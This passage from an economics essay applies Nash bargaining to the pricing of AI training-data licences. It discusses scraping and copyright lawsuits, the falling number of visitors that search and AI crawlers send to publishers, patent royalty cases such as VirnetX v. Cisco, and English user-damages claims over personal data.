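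Four of the 73 entries are coded as litigation. Jia and colleagues treat them as deals that the parties made with a possible court case in mind. But these entries, which include *Getty Images v. Stability AI* and *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, look more like lawsuits in which no licence was agreed, so the number of actual deals is probably 69 or lower. The status of several other entries is unclear. The collection also leans towards large, English-language and American agreements, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge.

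Six deals mention sharing revenue with the people who made the content, but only HarperCollins's has a public figure. Reddit had signed data licences worth $203 million by early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Jia and colleagues attribute such results partly to unequal bargaining power. The price formula suggests a simpler cause, which is that a user who has accepted terms of service letting the platform license every post has nothing left to withhold. The platform's disagreement payoff with that user is already the full value of the post, so the surplus is zero and so is the user's share, however skilled or patient the user is.

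Jia and colleagues propose that developers test datasets in small experiments and pay according to the predicted improvement in the model. This would help them estimate the value of the data, which is often the hardest input to estimate, but it would not determine how the buyer and seller divide that value. In the feature-trading simulations, the buyer could measure the gain exactly, and the seller still received almost none of it.

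### How scraping and lawsuits change the disagreement point

AI developers have often copied the data with web crawlers before talks begin. Their alternative to a licence is then to keep the data and risk a lawsuit.

Suppose a publisher would win such a lawsuit with probability q and receive an award A, and each side would spend k on lawyers. The data has already brought the developer a value of V. Without a settlement, the publisher expects qA − k and the developer expects V − qA − k. These add up to V − 2k, so a settlement saves only the legal costs, and with equal bargaining weights the Nash price is

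P = qA

The value of the data has dropped out. The table uses V = 100, A = 150 and k = 10.

| Publisher's chance of winning | Publisher without a settlement | Developer without a settlement | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 75 | 15 |
| 40% | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| 80% | 110 | −30 | 120 |

In the last row the developer pays more than the data was worth to it. Bargaining strength matters little here, because even a publisher that took the entire surplus would get only 10 more than the table shows. Most of the bargaining is over q and A.

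Several US rulings in 2025 on fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission, changed estimates of q. In February, the judge in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* rejected the fair use defence of a company that had used legal summaries to build a competing search tool. In June, Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a language model on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Two days later, the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* ruled for Meta on the evidence before the court, but warned that training without permission would often be unlawful because models could flood the market with competing works.

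Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion for past copying from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. US law allows damages of between $750 and $150,000 per work when the infringement is wilful, so a court could have awarded far more, even though Anthropic had won on training itself. The payment is best read as the price of that legal risk. It is close to HarperCollins's $2,500 per book, but probably by coincidence, since the HarperCollins figure is for a licence for future use.

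For future use, the rulings affect the developer's disagreement payoff. If training on scraped pages is lawful, the developer already has most of the value without a deal, and a publisher can charge only for what scraping can't supply, such as archives behind a paywall or a fast, clean feed of new articles. If such training is unlawful and the developer obeys the law, its disagreement payoff falls to what it could do with other data, and the price returns to the ordinary Nash solution.

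The deals can also affect the rulings. US courts consider whether copying harms the market for a work. In 2025, the judge in the Ross case took a potential market for training data into account, but the judges in the Anthropic and Meta cases did not accept lost training fees as a reason against fair use. If the Ross judge's view prevails, each signed licence helps to prove that such a market exists, which would raise the next publisher's chance of winning and so its price. A developer would then have a reason to avoid licences, or to describe them as payment for something else. Because data is non-rival, a publisher can license it to one developer while suing another, as The New York Times did in 2025 when it licensed its articles to Amazon during its lawsuit against OpenAI.

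### When voluntary bargaining keeps content available

Publishers used to let search engines copy their pages for free because the engines sent them readers. The value of those readers to the publisher enters the price formula as a positive side benefit, e. Suppose a site's pages are worth 30 to a search or AI company, copying costs nothing, and neither side has a fallback. The Nash price is then (30 − e)/2.

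| Effect of copying on the site's other income | Surplus | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 30, through visitors | 60 | 0 |
| 10, through fewer visitors | 40 | 10 |
| −20, because answers replace visits | 10 | 25 |
| −40 | −10 | No deal |

The chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, said in June 2025 that Google crawled 18 pages for every visitor it sent to a publisher, compared with two a decade earlier. He put OpenAI's ratio at 1,500 to one. Publishers that get fewer visitors in return have less reason to allow free copying, so a move to paid licences doesn't require any change in bargaining strength.

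Whether the two sides make a deal also depends on the cost of negotiating it. In the third row the surplus is 10 and the site's half is 5. If negotiating costs the site 6 and the AI company 1, a deal would still leave them with a joint gain of 3. But the site spends its 6 before the price is settled, and money already spent doesn't change the Nash split. The site expects to lose 1, so it doesn't start negotiating. A small site is more likely to put up a paywall or block the crawler, and it may close if it was barely covering its costs.

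The risk differs greatly between publishers. Universities, government agencies and Wikipedia publish mostly for reasons other than licence fees, and would probably keep publishing without a deal. Large news companies can afford lawyers and have signed many of the 73 deals. The content most at risk comes from specialist sites that depend on advertising and are too small to negotiate with every AI developer.

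Legal scholars have proposed a standard licence for such sites, with a fixed fee that a site may decline. This removes the cost of negotiating and would give a site that still negotiates an outside option. By the outside option principle, a standard fee worth 4 would have no effect on a site that expects to gain 5 from negotiating, while a fee worth 7 would raise its gain to 7. The fee is hard to set because sites leave anyway if it is too low, and developers do without the content if it is too high. A fee open to everybody could even reduce the amount of free material, because sites that would have stayed open might put up barriers to qualify.

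### The even split in US patent cases

Courts sometimes have to set a price for a deal that never took place. In US patent law, an infringer owes at least a reasonable royalty. Juries often estimate it by imagining a negotiation just before the infringement began, in which both sides knew that the patent was valid and infringed. The assumption that both sides knew this removes q from the calculation and leaves a problem close to Nash's.

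*VirnetX v. Cisco Systems*, which the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit decided in 2014, is the leading ruling on the Nash solution. VirnetX held patents on secure communication, and a jury had awarded it $368 million against Apple, in part for the video-calling service FaceTime. In one of several calculations, VirnetX's expert estimated the extra profit that Apple earned from FaceTime and started with an equal split as the Nash solution. The expert then adjusted the split to 45% for VirnetX and 55% for Apple because VirnetX was in a weaker bargaining position, which gave VirnetX $588 million.

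The appeals court threw out the award. It wrote that the Nash theorem "itself asserts nothing about what situations in the real world fit those premises", and that the expert had not shown that the case fit them. Adjusting the split afterwards did not fix the problem, because the starting point had no basis in the facts. The court compared the method with an older rule of thumb, which it had rejected in 2011, that gave patent owners 25% of the expected profit. Also in 2011, Judge Alsup objected in *Oracle v. Google* to "clothing a fifty-percent assumption in an impenetrable facade of mathematics".

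The objection is easy to understand, since each percentage point was worth about $13 million if $588 million was 45% of the profit. An expert who had chosen one third would have arrived at about $436 million, and without the symmetry axiom the theory would not have ruled out that share.

This criticism can be answered only in part. The even split follows from Rubinstein's game when both sides are equally patient, and people in experiments often choose it, so it is less arbitrary than the 25% rule. The court also did not reject the rest of the method. An expert could still show from the evidence what the licence was worth, what each side would have done without it and how much delay would have cost each of them, and then derive the bargaining weight. Some trial judges had admitted testimony based on the Nash solution when the expert tied it to the parties' circumstances. But evidence about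 patience is scarce, and a company's borrowing rate is only a rough guide to it. For a data sale, the expert would also have to explain how many other buyers could have had the data.

### A hypothetical price for personal data

English courts have a related idea called user damages. Someone who uses another person's property without permission may owe a reasonable fee, even if the owner lost nothing. In *Wrotham Park Estate v Parkside Homes* (1974), a developer had built houses in breach of a restriction on the land. The judge imagined a negotiation to lift the restriction and awarded 5% of the developer's expected profit of about £50,000. In the price formula, that is a bargaining weight of 0.05, compared with 0.5 for an even split.

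The argument for applying this to personal data is that a company that tracks people without consent has taken something it would otherwise have had to buy. The people it tracked may have lost no money and felt no distress, but they lost the chance to charge a fee. In *Lloyd v Google*, which tested a version of this argument, the consumer campaigner Richard Lloyd sued on behalf of more than four million iPhone users whose browsing Google had allegedly tracked in 2011 and 2012. He sought the same sum for each user and suggested £750, which would have come to about £3 billion.

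The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in 2021. It held that the Data Protection Act 1998 gave compensation only for damage or distress caused by a breach, not for the breach itself or the loss of control over data. It added that the claim would have failed even if user damages had been available. A fee would depend on what data Google collected about each person and how it used that data, and Lloyd had chosen not to prove anything about any individual. The only breach certain to be common to all the claimants was minimal, and the court thought the hypothetical fee for it would be nothing.

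The second reason is close to an economist's objection, because the value to the buyer and the cost to the seller both differ from person to person. But the price also depends on who takes part in the hypothetical negotiation. Suppose the data of four million users brings a company £40 million, but losing any one user's data would cost it only £1, since the other users' data is a good substitute. If each user bargains alone and everyone expects the other deals to go ahead, the Nash price is 50p each, or £2 million in total. If one body bargains for all of them and can withhold all the data, the price is £20 million, or £5 each. A court would have to choose between these two negotiations before it could calculate a fee, and the same choice arises for the data unions that Jia and colleagues suggest for writers and photographers.
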